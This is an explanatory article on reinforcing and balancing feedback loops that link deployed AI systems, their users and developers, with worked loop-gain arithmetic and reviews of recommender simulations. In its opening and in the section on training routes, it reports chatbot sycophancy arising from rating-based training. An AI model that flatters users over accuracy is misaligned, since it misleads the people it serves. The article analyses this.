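# Reinforcing feedback loops between deployed AI systems, their users and developers

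## Reinforcing and balancing feedback, and the three parties in the loop

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity. Widely used AI systems are part of several such loops. A chatbot or a recommender system (software that selects and ranks content for each user, usually from past behaviour) affects what its users do and believe. Their reactions reach the developer as ratings, usage figures, data and revenue. The developer uses these to build the next version, which affects users again. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because it flattered users excessively. The update had been trained partly on users' ratings.

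A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the same direction, as when savings earn interest and that interest earns more interest. A balancing loop opposes a change, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Engineers usually call these positive and negative feedback, though "positive" does not mean good. With AI systems, people worry about runaway, in which a change grows without limit or until something outside the loop stops it. Whether a reinforcing loop runs away depends on how strongly it pushes and what opposes it.

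### From steering engines to social systems

Engineers built balancing loops long before anyone had a general theory of them. James Watt's governor for the steam engine has two balls on rods that swing outward as a shaft spins faster. Their movement closes the intake valves when the engine speeds up and opens them when it slows. The mathematician Norbert Wiener grouped the governor with the thermostat and the steering engine of a ship. In all of them, he explained in *Cybernetics* (1948), the gap between the intended and the actual state becomes an input that acts to close the gap.

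Wiener had come to the subject through wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns with the engineer Julian Bigelow. Both men suspected that voluntary movement in people also works by feedback. To test this, they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there is an illness in which a patient who reaches for something overshoots and goes into uncontrollable swings. Rosenblueth answered at once that there is. It is called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. A patient who reaches for a cigarette swings his hand past it, then back past it the other way, repeatedly. Engineers were already familiar with negative feedback by then. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, cybernetics began by generalising it as far as possible, to animals and people as well as machines.

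Nearly all of Wiener's examples are balancing loops. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, argued that the field had neglected loops that amplify deviations. In one of his examples, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens it, and the wider crack then holds more water. Another is the growth of a city on a uniform plain. A farmer settles at an arbitrary spot, others follow, one of them opens a tool shop, a village forms around the shop, and the village makes nearby farming more profitable. A historian will find no geographical feature that explains the city's location, because the loop amplified the first farmer's accidental choice.

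Maruyama concluded from this that similar conditions can produce dissimilar results, even in a fully deterministic world. The city in his example would presumably remain even if the first farmer left. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing a cause does not undo its effect.

The same paper gives a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart: a loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links and balancing if it has an odd number. A link is one causal step in a loop, and it is negative if a rise in one quantity causes a fall in the next. In Maruyama's diagram of a growing city, more people produce more garbage, more garbage breeds more bacteria, more bacteria cause more disease, and more disease reduces the population. That loop has one negative link, so it is balancing. But more people also bring modernisation, which brings sanitation, which reduces disease, and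 disease reduces the population. The two negative links in this loop cancel, so it is reinforcing. Both loops operate in the same city at once, and the rule does not determine which prevails. Maruyama wrote that one has to know how strong each loop is to tell.

Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned such diagrams into calculations. In the mid-1950s, managers at General Electric were puzzled that employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell on a three-year cycle, which the ordinary business cycle did not explain well. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand, period by period, and found that the rules alone produced the cycle. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* dates the field from those calculations. His book *Industrial Dynamics* followed in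 1961. Lane and Sterman's *Jay Wright Forrester* (2011) describes the method as combining feedback control theory with digital computing. Its most famous product was the world model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote that book, later became the best-known teacher of the subject.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change. It equals the product of the strengths of the links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of agreeableness in a chatbot's answers raises its ratings by 0.6 units, and that training on each extra unit of ratings adds 1.5 units of agreeableness to the next version. The gain is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9.

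If a one-off push raises the quantity by 1 and the loop has a gain of 1.2, the deviation is 1.2 after one round, 1.44 after two and about 6.2 after ten. With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.11 after ten rounds. Both loops are reinforcing, since each passes the change on in the same direction, but the deviation keeps growing only if the gain is above 1.

If a push continues, adding 1 in every round, and the loop returns a fraction g (the gain) of the previous level, the level rises from 1 to 1 + g, then to 1 + g + g², and so on. When g is between 0 and 1, the level approaches a limit L that satisfies L = 1 + gL, so L = 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the effect of the push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

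| Loop gain | One-off deviation of 1, after ten rounds | Sustained push of 1, final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | no final level |

So a reinforcing loop can greatly amplify a tendency without growing indefinitely, though people often overlook this when they talk loosely about "feedback loops". A tenfold amplification of a bad tendency would be serious in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it would call for a different response from one that kept growing.

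When the gain is near 1, small differences in it greatly change the eventual effect. A gain of 0.95 gives a twentyfold effect and 0.99 a hundredfold one. An experimenter who measured a gain of 0.95, give or take 0.1, could not tell whether the eventual effect was about sevenfold or unlimited. Early observations don't help much either. Under a steady push of 1, a loop with a gain of 0.9 reaches 2.71 in the third round and a loop with a gain of 1.1 reaches 3.31, which in noisy data would look like the same upward curve. The amount added each round is a better guide than the level, because it shrinks when the gain is 0.9 (1, 0.9, 0.81) and grows when the gain is 1.1 (1, 1.1, 1.21).

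The formula also shows why weakening a single link can be effective. If the developer in the invented example halved the effect of agreeableness on ratings, from 0.6 to 0.3, the gain would drop from 0.9 to 0.45 and the final amplification from ten to about 1.8. Meadows, who ranked places to intervene in a system by effectiveness, held that reducing the gain of a reinforcing loop is usually more effective than strengthening a balancing one.

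The same arithmetic applies to balancing loops, but with a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, a sustained push of 1 settles at 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so the loop removes only a third of the effect.

### Saturation and delay

No real quantity grows at 20 percent a round for ever. A loop weakens as the quantity nears a ceiling, which is called saturation. For example, a company runs out of people who have never tried its product, or a user runs out of hours in the day. Suppose the factor by which a quantity grows each round starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line as the quantity rises, reaching 1 at a level of 100. At first the growth looks like the runaway case. At 50 the quantity grows by 10 percent a round, at 90 by 2 percent, and at 100 it stops growing. If something then nudges it up to 101, it falls back to about 100.8 a round later. The same rule that drives growth at low levels holds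 the quantity steady near 100.

In Maruyama's example, investment raises capital and capital allows more investment, but income tax takes a bigger share as profits grow, until capital levels off. Early, steep growth is therefore poor evidence of where a loop will end, because that growth looks much the same whether the ceiling is near or very far off.

Saturation can make a system more dangerous when the loop that saturates is a balancing one. Meadows (2008), in *Why Systems Surprise Us*, gives the example of the spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir and spruce in North American forests. In most years birds, spiders, wasps and disease keep it scarce, and over a wide range its predators multiply faster as its numbers rise. Past a certain point the predators cannot multiply any faster, so the balancing loop saturates and the budworm population explodes until it has eaten its food supply.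 Foresters who sprayed insecticide from the 1950s onward killed the predators along with the pest and kept the fir dense, which held large areas permanently on the edge of an outbreak. New Brunswick spent $12.5 million on spraying in 1980 alone, and the budworm still killed trees.

Delay can ruin a balancing loop that has plenty of strength left. Wiener described a ship's steering mechanism in which the correction is too abrupt for the lag in the machinery. The rudder overshoots, the correction of the overshoot overshoots further, and the mechanism swings until it breaks down. A single line of arithmetic reproduces this. Let x be the deviation from some target, and let a controller subtract half of the deviation at each step, but half of the deviation as it stood d steps earlier:

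x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t−d)

Start from a deviation of 1, with none before it.

| Delay d | Successive extremes of x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 with no overshoot | settles quickly |
| 1 | 1, −0.25, 0.06 | overshoots a little and settles |
| 2 | 1, −0.75, 0.56, −0.41 | swings for a long time and settles |
| 3 | 1, −1.25, 1.5, −1.78 | swings ever more widely |

With a delay of three steps, the deviation reaches zero by step 5, but the controller is still using readings of 1 taken at steps 2 and 3, so it keeps subtracting and drives x down to −1 by step 7. It then overshoots in the other direction. The problem is the age of the controller's information, not its aim or strength. Even so, if the controller subtracted 0.4 of the old deviation instead of 0.5, the swings would die away with the same delay. A developer who retunes a model based on last quarter's complaints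 is in roughly this position, and a forceful response could do worse than a mild one.

### What the sign of a loop leaves open

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have written a lot about feedback loops, often in imprecise terms. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) uses the mathematics of dynamical systems to make the vocabulary more precise. It makes two corrections that apply to chatbots as much as to the lending, college admissions and recommender systems it mostly discusses.

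Some writers use "positive" and "negative" feedback to mean desirable and undesirable feedback. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that describes a "negative feedback loop" in which prison cuts people off from finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend. The outcome is bad, but in the engineering sense the loop is positive because it amplifies. Reinforcing loops can also be welcome, as when a medical chatbot becomes more accurate as more doctors correct it, and a balancing loop may hold a system in a condition that nobody wants.

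The sign of a loop also does not determine whether the system is stable, meaning that it converges to a predictable resting point rather than oscillating or growing without bound. Saturation can limit the growth of a reinforcing loop, and designers of signal amplifiers use positive feedback on purpose. Negative feedback can fail to stabilise a system, as the delayed controller shows. The same system may amplify disturbances of one frequency and damp those of another. In linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes, positive feedback causes instability only if the gain is at least 1. The loop with a gain of 0.9 is linear and reinforcing, and it settles. Pagan and colleagues' statement that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is therefore too strong if taken literally.

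They propose asking instead whether the whole system converges, and whether anyone would want the state it converges to. The second question matters because a stable system can still produce a bad result. For example, a recommender they simulated stabilised with its users' interests polarised.

Their classification sorts loops by the part of a prediction system that the system's own decisions end up changing. It has five types:

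- A *sampling* loop changes who uses the system, as when a voice assistant serves non-native speakers badly, they give up on it, and later versions learn even less about their speech.
- An *individual* loop changes the person, as when a news recommender shifts the political opinions that it then tries to predict.
- A *feature* loop changes only the recorded signs of a person, as when the time someone spends on a topic depends on how often the software showed it, whatever their real interest.
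- An *ML model* loop (for machine learning) changes which cases enter the training data, as when a hiring algorithm finds out about the skills only of the candidates the company hired.
- An *outcome* loop changes the result that the system was trying to predict, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest and thereby makes default likelier.

Several of these loops can operate at once. Individual and feature loops also have versions that Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, in which people respond strategically, for example by opening extra credit lines to improve a score without becoming more able to repay. The five types covered every example in the 24 papers the team reviewed, but those papers take the decision rule, and the organisation that sets it, more or less as given. None of the five types passes through a company's revenue or its choice of what to build next, routes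 that may matter a great deal for commercial AI.

### Users, system and developer

The feedback loops around a deployed AI system involve three parties. The users are the people who talk to the system or scroll through what it selects. The system is a trained model together with the product around it, including its interface and any stored memory of past conversations. The developer is the company that trains, sells and revises the system. Influence can pass between these parties and return to its source by at least four routes, which differ mainly in who takes part and how long the full loop takes.

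The shortest loop runs within a conversation and does not involve the developer. A chatbot generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so a user's reaction to one answer becomes part of the input for the next. If a user voices a suspicion and gets a sympathetic answer, they may state it more firmly in the next message, and the system then responds to that firmer statement. Each cycle takes seconds or minutes. The model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, do not change, but a product with memory can continue the exchange for months.

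Feedback also takes a slower route, from one release to the next, through training. A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward signal, the score that further training teaches the chatbot to increase. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer agreement, this training will produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users can also enter the reward signal, in which case the people the model affects also influence its later training.

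Developers also learn from users who never rate anything. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product over the same period and compares their behaviour. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference in engagement (measured use, such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent or return visits) can be attributed to the versions. A company that then ships whichever version brought people back more often has added a link to the loop, even if no one there sees it that way. One full cycle, from one release to the next, takes weeks or months. Feedback between users and developers can also form a balancing loop, when users complain and the developer responds.

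A longer loop runs through money. Heavier use brings in subscriptions and helps to attract investors, and the developer spends the money on computing power for larger models, which may draw in more users. This loop works even if users never rate an answer or donate data. Each cycle takes perhaps a year or more because data centres take time to build, so any correction through this loop arrives late.

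The loop can run without outside users when the developer's own staff use the system to write code, run experiments and analyse results for its successor, which makes the developer the user as well. If the successor is better at this work, it may help the staff build the following model sooner. The loop then runs inside a single company, where outsiders have little chance to observe it.

These routes share links. A user's preference for agreement can influence a single conversation, the ratings used in training, and the decision to renew a subscription, so anything that strengthens or weakens that preference changes the gain of all three loops.

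## How researchers test whether a loop is closed

A deployed system can influence itself only through a chain of several links, and most experiments measure only one. For example, a trial might find that people who talk to a flattering chatbot become more certain of their opinions, which would establish a link from the system to its users. For a loop to exist, those users must also do something that reaches the developer, such as giving higher ratings, and the developer must use those ratings in a way that makes the next model more flattering. If either step fails, the loop is not closed, though the flattery may still harm users.

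Pagan and colleagues point out that retraining a model on fresh data does not close a loop either. A predictive policing program that gets data only on crimes in neighbourhoods where it sent patrols is in a closed loop, because its earlier output affects which data it receives. If the records included every crime, whether or not officers were nearby, the loop would be open even if the police retrained the program weekly. Likewise, a lender whose high interest rates cause defaults is in a loop only if it uses data on those defaults, for instance to train its next model.

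### Four questions about any loop

Anyone who claims that an AI system is part of a reinforcing loop should be able to answer four questions:

1. **Has someone measured each link?** One unmeasured link leaves the whole loop a conjecture, however good the evidence for the rest.
2. **Does the last link feed the first?** The chain has to end in the quantity it began with. If it begins with how often a model agrees with users and ends with how long its answers are, nothing has come back.
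3. **Is the gain above or below 1?** This determines whether a change keeps growing or settles.
4. **Does the effect persist after someone removes the cause?** If it does, withdrawing a model will not undo what the model did.

A loop may have well-measured links but a gain of only 0.1. An effect may also persist without a loop, as when a user picks up a false belief from a chatbot once and keeps it for years.

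### Multiplying the links

Suppose researchers have measured both links of a short loop. When a model shifts by one unit towards agreeing with users, the users' views shift by 0.4 units. When the developer retrains on what the users write, the next model shifts half as much as the users did. The gain is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the total amplification is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

With large enough samples, both links may be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such results. Two papers could each report one link as evidence of a feedback loop, and they would be right that the loop exists, but four-fifths of the final effect would occur without it.

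Rough measurements are enough to rule out runaway in this case, as long as the links don't get stronger. If each link could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the gain would lie between 0.12 and 0.30, and the amplification between about 1.14 and 1.43. The same errors would matter far more if the gain were close to 1.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. If half of the users shift by 0.8 units and the other half don't shift at all, the average is still 0.4. But if the users who shift also write nearly everything the developer trains on, the gain is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the amplification is 1.67. The gain depends on how strongly the system affects the people whose behaviour reaches the developer, and they may be a small and unusual group.

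Other loops that pass through the same quantity also affect the amplification. If users' complaints add a balancing loop with a gain of −0.3 to a reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.9, and both loops take the same time, the combined gain is 0.6 and the amplification drops from 10 to 2.5. A researcher who measured the reinforcing loop perfectly but ignored the complaints would overstate the amplification by a factor of four.

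### What a diagram of arrows leaves out

Drawing a loop is much easier than measuring one. A causal-loop diagram consists of words joined by arrows, each marked with the direction of the effect. Some of the sharpest criticism of these diagrams comes from system dynamics, the field that Forrester founded. Richardson (1986) set out an objection in *Problems with causal‐loop diagrams* and later restated it in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, using an epidemic as an example.

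By then many people labelled an arrow "S" if the two quantities it connects change in the same direction and "O" if they change in opposite directions. An "S" arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people literally means that the number of sick falls when the infection rate falls. That is false in Richardson's example, where nobody recovers. Late in the epidemic fewer people catch the disease each week, but every new case still adds to the total. The number of sick is a stock, a quantity that accumulates, and the infection rate is a flow into it. Richardson argued that any complete loop contains at least one stock, so at least one arrow in every loop labelled this way is wrong.

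The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If 1,000 people became dependent on a chatbot last month and 500 did so this month, the total number of dependent users still rose this month unless at least 500 people stopped being dependent. A reader could take an arrow marked "S" to mean that the total fell.

Textbooks in the field avoid this problem with a stricter definition, under which a link is positive if a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been. Schaffernicht, in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, reports that his business students strongly preferred the simpler definition, in which both quantities move in the same direction. The strict definition is harder to apply because nobody observes what would otherwise have happened, so experimenters estimate it with a control group. Without such an estimate, researchers cannot establish or rule out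 a link from whether two curves rise together or move apart. Richardson thought the stricter wording merely hid the difference between stocks and flows. He preferred plus and minus signs, which can also mean "adds to" and "subtracts from", or diagrams that show the stocks explicitly.

Signs also leave out magnitude, so a loop with a gain of 0.2 looks the same as one with a gain of 1.2. A modeller can draw a short line across an arrow to mark a delay, but the line does not show how long the delay is. Schaffernicht adds that the diagrams cannot show an effect that builds up gradually. He would ban the diagrams from teaching but let experienced modellers keep using them.

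Geoff Coyle, another system dynamicist, asked in 2000 whether some situations are so uncertain that a simulation adds nothing to a diagram. Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation nearly always adds something. Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, wrote that they agreed on much but still differed on how much quantification is worth. In the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, Jack Homer later suggested a grading scheme borrowed from medicine. An "A" requires good evidence for the causal structure, a match between the model's output and historical data, and a model that researchers can formally test. Researchers can't formally test a diagram, so it can get a "B" at best. A simulation with little evidence behind it may be no more reliable than a good diagram.

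In *Bridging the Divide*, Clancy and Zaini try to reconcile the two camps and argue that the camps' models share four of five defining characteristics. The models differ on the fifth, which is whether their equations are mathematical or "mental", as in "more use brings more revenue". This difference determines whether a model can be used to test for runaway, because nobody can calculate a gain from a mental equation.

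### Experiments, release dates and simulations

The most reliable evidence about a link comes from randomised experiments, such as an A/B test of a more agreeable model against the ordinary one. A developer can test the return link in a similar way, by training one copy of a model on each group's data and comparing the copies. This requires control of the training process, which outsiders do not have for a commercial chatbot. Experimenters also tend to compare very different versions because large differences are easier to detect, but a link may be weaker or stronger for the small changes between real releases.

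Researchers can test whether effects persist by switching a system on and off, as one experiment did with the ranked feed on the social network X. Withdrawing the whole system cuts the loop, so any remaining effect comes from what users have retained, such as habits or beliefs. If the developer removes only the original push, such as an instruction to flatter, and keeps retraining, the loop continues, and the speed at which the effect fades gives an estimate of the gain. With a gain of 0.2, a level of 1.25 falls to 0.25 after one round and 0.05 after two. With a gain of 0.9, a level of 10 falls to 9, then 8.1, and takes 22 rounds to drop below 1. If each round is a three-month release cycle, those 22 rounds take five and a half years, and an observer who stopped after one year could mistake the slow decline for hysteresis.

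A model's release date can serve as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that separates two conditions almost as randomisation would. Users do not choose the day a company replaces its model, so a sudden break in their behaviour that day probably comes from the change. One study of chat logs relies on this reasoning. This method lets researchers study a real product at full scale, but a release often brings press coverage, new features and new users at the same time, and these could also cause the break. A break also shows only that the model affects users. To show that users affect later models in return, researchers would have to trace the changed behaviour into a later model's training.

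In a simulation, researchers can run the whole loop for any number of rounds and cut it at any point. Pagan and colleagues closed different loops in the same simulated recommender. In one run, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The group less interested in the item on offer shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another run, the recommendations changed only the system's record of users' interests. That loop gradually eliminated an initial underestimate of one group's interest. Because the results depend on rules the researchers wrote, a simulation can show that a loop could have some effect, but not that any company's loop has it.

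### Logs that the system has already shaped

Much of the evidence about deployed systems comes from logs of what users clicked, watched or wrote. A user who watched ten cooking videos may love cooking, or may have been shown little else. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding. It affects both researchers who study the logs and developers who train the next recommender on them.

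They simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item based on its place in the list and a slightly imperfect estimate of how much they would like it. In one condition, users saw only new items in random order for 50 rounds, then the recommender trained once and ran for 50 more. In the other, the recommender trained after ten such random-order rounds and retrained on all the data so far in each of the remaining 90.

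To measure how alike users had become, the team paired each user with the user whom the recommender represented most similarly. They divided the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked, then compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that ranked items by true taste. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except a random one pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept rising without a matching benefit to users. Users who benefited least from the recommendations generally had the most overlap. Tastes could not converge in this simulation, but an analyst with only the logs could easily conclude that they had.

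Some of the gap between the two recommenders may come from differences other than retraining. The one that trained once had 50 rounds of data unaffected by its own recommendations, while the other had ten. It could also recommend only items that existed when it trained, and users never picked the same item twice, so its influence may have faded as fewer of those items were left to pick. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for studying recommenders, uses the same contrast between single and repeated training to isolate the loop.

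Confounded logs also distort tests of new systems. MovieLens, a research website, recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of similar people. Researchers often use its public data to compare recommenders, and Chaney and colleagues expect other collaborative filters to get inflated scores on that data. They advise companies to record both what the system recommended and what users did. Analysts can then reweight the data to correct for the system's influence. In a preliminary test, reweighting made the simulated users better off and less alike. Chatbot logs already contain everything the system wrote, but not what the user would have written after a different reply.

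### Effects that appear only when everyone is exposed

A trial on individual users can measure a link accurately and still miss the loop. In the worked example, suppose that 1 percent of users get the more agreeable model and the developer retrains on all users' data, weighted equally. The trial group's shift then moves the next model by 0.002 units instead of 0.2. If both groups then get that model, this small effect also cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. They would measure a shift of 0.4 in users' views, while a release to everyone would eventually produce 0.4 × 1.25, or 0.5. With a gain of 0.9, they would measure only a tenth of the eventual effect.

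Some effects also occur only with a large audience. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on data about their customers' behaviour. A studio has little reason to change its films for 1 percent of its audience, but may do so when the whole audience shifts.

Variety can rise for each individual while it falls across the population. If ten readers each follow a different topic and a recommender then gives all of them the same three, each reader goes from one topic to three, but the group goes from ten to three. A trial that counted topics per reader would record an improvement. To detect the loss across the group, Chaney and colleagues also compared randomly paired users. Every recommender except the random one made the paired users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the one that ranked items by popularity had the largest effect.

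Researchers can get closer to full exposure by randomising whole towns or countries, so that friends and local publishers experience the change together. With only 20 towns, though, chance differences between them can hide a moderate effect. If one model serves all the towns, retraining it also carries the effect into the control group. To prevent that, researchers would have to train a separate model for each group, which is feasible for a small recommender but very expensive for a leading chatbot.

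## Recommender systems and their users

A video site with millions of clips can show each visitor only a few at a time. Its recommender system predicts how likely the visitor is to watch each clip, ranks the clips by that prediction and displays the top ones. It then records which clips the visitor watches and which they ignore, and updates its predictions before the next visit. Someone who watches two clips about woodworking will therefore see more woodworking clips, which gives them more chances to watch them.

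This loop can narrow what people see even if their tastes never change, as happened in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Another loop works by changing the user's tastes. After a month of woodworking clips, the visitor may like woodworking more and so watch more of it, or they may be tired of it.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two terms that many writers treat as synonyms. In the paper, a "filter bubble" is the software's selection of limited content, and an "echo chamber" is a change in the user, whose interest in something grows or shrinks with repeated exposure. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a person can become obsessed with a topic they always look up themselves, which is an echo chamber without a filter bubble.

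### Interest that goes to an extreme

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a number μ stands for a user's interest in each item, positive for liking and negative for dislike. In every round the system shows some items, the user clicks or doesn't, and the interest in each of those items shifts by an amount that may depend on its current level and on chance. The distance a user has moved by round t combines the changes across all items:

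d(t) = √ Σ [μ(t) − μ(0)]²

A user's interests are *weakly degenerate* if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks again. They are *strongly degenerate* if the distance eventually exceeds any given limit and stays above it. Interests can degenerate through growing dislike as well as growing liking.

To find out when this happens, the team left the recommender out and assumed that the user sees a single item repeatedly. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only some level of interest above which each showing has a chance of raising it further and below which each showing has a chance of lowering it. This is easy to satisfy. Even an interest that moved up or down at random, with no feedback, would be weakly degenerate, because a random walk eventually wanders arbitrarily far. Strong degeneracy, which is the version that matters for runaway,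 also requires a maximum size for each change and a consistent push outward. The average change must be upward by at least some fixed amount at very high levels of interest, and downward by at least some fixed amount at very low levels.

The simplest case is a straight-line rule:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

Here k sets how strongly current interest affects its own change, and b is a constant drift. The rule has a resting point at −b/k. Each showing multiplies the distance from that point by 1 + k, which is therefore the loop gain. Interest settles at the resting point if k is between −2 and 0, but moves away from it exponentially if k is above 0. For example, the invented values k = 0.05 and b = −0.05 put the resting point at 1. A user who starts at 1.1 then reaches about 14 after 100 showings, while one who starts at 0.9 falls to about −12. With the signs of k and b reversed, both users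 end up within 0.001 of 1.

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the chance that a user with interest μ clicks is 1/(1 + e^−μ). This is already 99.3 percent at an interest of 5, so users with interests of 10 and 1,000 would behave almost identically. The researchers note that their results also apply to a bounded scale, where degeneracy means approaching the end of the scale. So when an interest grows without limit in the equations, the person's behaviour may simply level off, though at an extreme that the person might not have chosen.

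The simulated user had 100 items to choose from and saw five at a time for 5,000 rounds. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a fixed step, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Each item had its own step, between −0.01 and 0.01. The user tires of items with a negative step, because each click lowers interest in them. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but for items with negative steps the rule as written pulls interest back towards zero.

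They compared five recommenders. One picked items at random, and another, given the user's exact interests, always picked the current favourites. Two standard learning algorithms mixed items that had done well with items they had little data on. The last recommender picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click. It produced the most clicks in the long run and the fastest degeneration. With every recommender except the random one, the items on display and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Random selection also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

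Adding a little randomness to the recommender that knew the user's favourites sped up the degeneration, because the recommender came across items for which the user's interest changed in larger steps. Adding more randomness then gradually slowed it. The most effective remedy was a steady supply of new items. In a fixed catalogue, at least one item must be shown infinitely often, but if the catalogue grows fast enough, the system can limit how many times it shows each item. When the catalogue grew from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 rounds, random selection stopped the degeneration, and a learning algorithm that always tried unseen items first nearly stopped it. The other learning algorithm needed five new items every round. The two recommenders that knew the user perfectly kept degenerating at every growth rate the team tested.

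Real video sites add new clips all the time, but this doesn't necessarily enlarge the catalogue as the model defines it, because an "item" can also be a category. If a user is interested in a conspiracy theory rather than a particular clip about it, a thousand new clips on the same theory add no new items.

### Tastes that move towards the catalogue

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from a different picture of taste. They describe a user's preferences as an arrow p of length 1 that points in some direction among many possible attributes, such as genres or themes. Each item is also an arrow of length 1, called q. The user's affinity for an item is the product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When the user sees an item, the preference changes to

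p + η(p·q)q

and the model then rescales it to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. People who like an item move towards it, and people who dislike it move away.

This is a reinforcing loop with a ceiling, since affinity can't exceed 1. From the formula one can work out what happens when the system shows the same item repeatedly to a user with η = 0.1:

| Times shown | Affinity, starting at 0.5 | Affinity, starting at 0.1 |
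|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.9999 | 0.996 |

Even an item that the user barely likes at first ends up as a nearly perfect match. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising users' ratings is almost trivial under these conditions. A recommender need only find an item the user likes slightly and keep showing it. Its total shortfall from perfect ratings then stays below a fixed amount, however long it runs. This makes it hard to judge a recommender by its ratings or viewing time, because the software could get a rating of 0.996 either by finding the user's taste or by producing it.

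If a recommender shows each user the item closest to their preferences, users near the same item all drift towards it and local variety disappears, which the two researchers call mode collapse. Users therefore don't necessarily split into hostile groups. Earlier work with the same rule for changing preferences found that users can polarise into two groups even without personalisation. When everyone saw the same content, those who liked it moved towards it and those who disliked it moved away.

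Dean and Morgenstern then ask whether a recommender could leave people's preferences roughly unchanged. Always showing the item closest to a user's taste fails, because the taste still drifts towards that item. A random mixture can work if suitable items lie on different sides of the user's taste. For example, if someone's taste lies midway between two similar styles of music, showing both equally often pulls it in opposite directions, and the effects largely cancel. Their guarantee that this works depends on users becoming less impressionable over time. The method also requires knowing the user's original taste, which the recommender can only infer by showing items that may change it.

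### Boredom as a brake

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people never tire of things they like. Dean and Morgenstern mention boredom only as a contrasting, negative feedback loop, and cite evidence that people soon get bored with very similar recommendations. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) adds boredom to a "bandit" problem, in which software repeatedly chooses among options and learns how rewarding each one is. An option's average reward is usually fixed in such problems, but here it falls each consecutive time the software picks the option and recovers towards its original level during a break.

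If the user tires of every option and regains interest in it in the same predictable way, the software does best by always choosing what the user would enjoy most at that moment. Otherwise it has to plan ahead, for instance by holding back a favourite until the user's interest recovers. The team's algorithm tries the options methodically, estimates how quickly the user tires of each one and regains interest, and draws up a schedule.

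Boredom can make a runaway loop settle. Suppose, in the straight-line rule, that each showing adds 5 percent to a user's interest through familiarity but removes 7 percent through boredom. The gain drops from 1.05 to 0.98, and interest goes to a resting point. It is less clear how reliable this effect is, because a viewer who is bored with one clip may want another on the same subject. Boredom may then limit interest in each clip but leave interest in the subject free to grow. Sophisticated recommenders also weaken the effect by design, rotating a user's favourites to keep each one fresh instead of wearing them out as a crude recommender does.

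### Five loops in one simulated recommender

Pagan and colleagues simulated a news site that recommended a single item to 1,000 users in two groups, and closed each of their five types of feedback loop separately. Each user had an interest in the item between 0 and 1. The software estimated this interest from the share of past recommendations the user had clicked, recommended the item if it predicted more than a 50 percent chance of a click, and retrained after every round.

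| Loop | What a recommendation changed | Where the simulation ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stayed on the site | The less interested group fell from 504 to 89 users |
| Individual | The user's actual interest | Interests split into very high and very low |
| Feature | The record of the user's interest | An initial underestimate of 0.2 for one group disappeared |
| ML model | Whose reactions entered the training data | Predictions became accurate quickly for the keener group and slowly for the other |
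| Outcome | The chance of a click, but not the interest | Predictions settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other |

None of the five loops grew without limit. In the outcome loop, people kept getting recommendations for something they had clicked on but didn't much care about.

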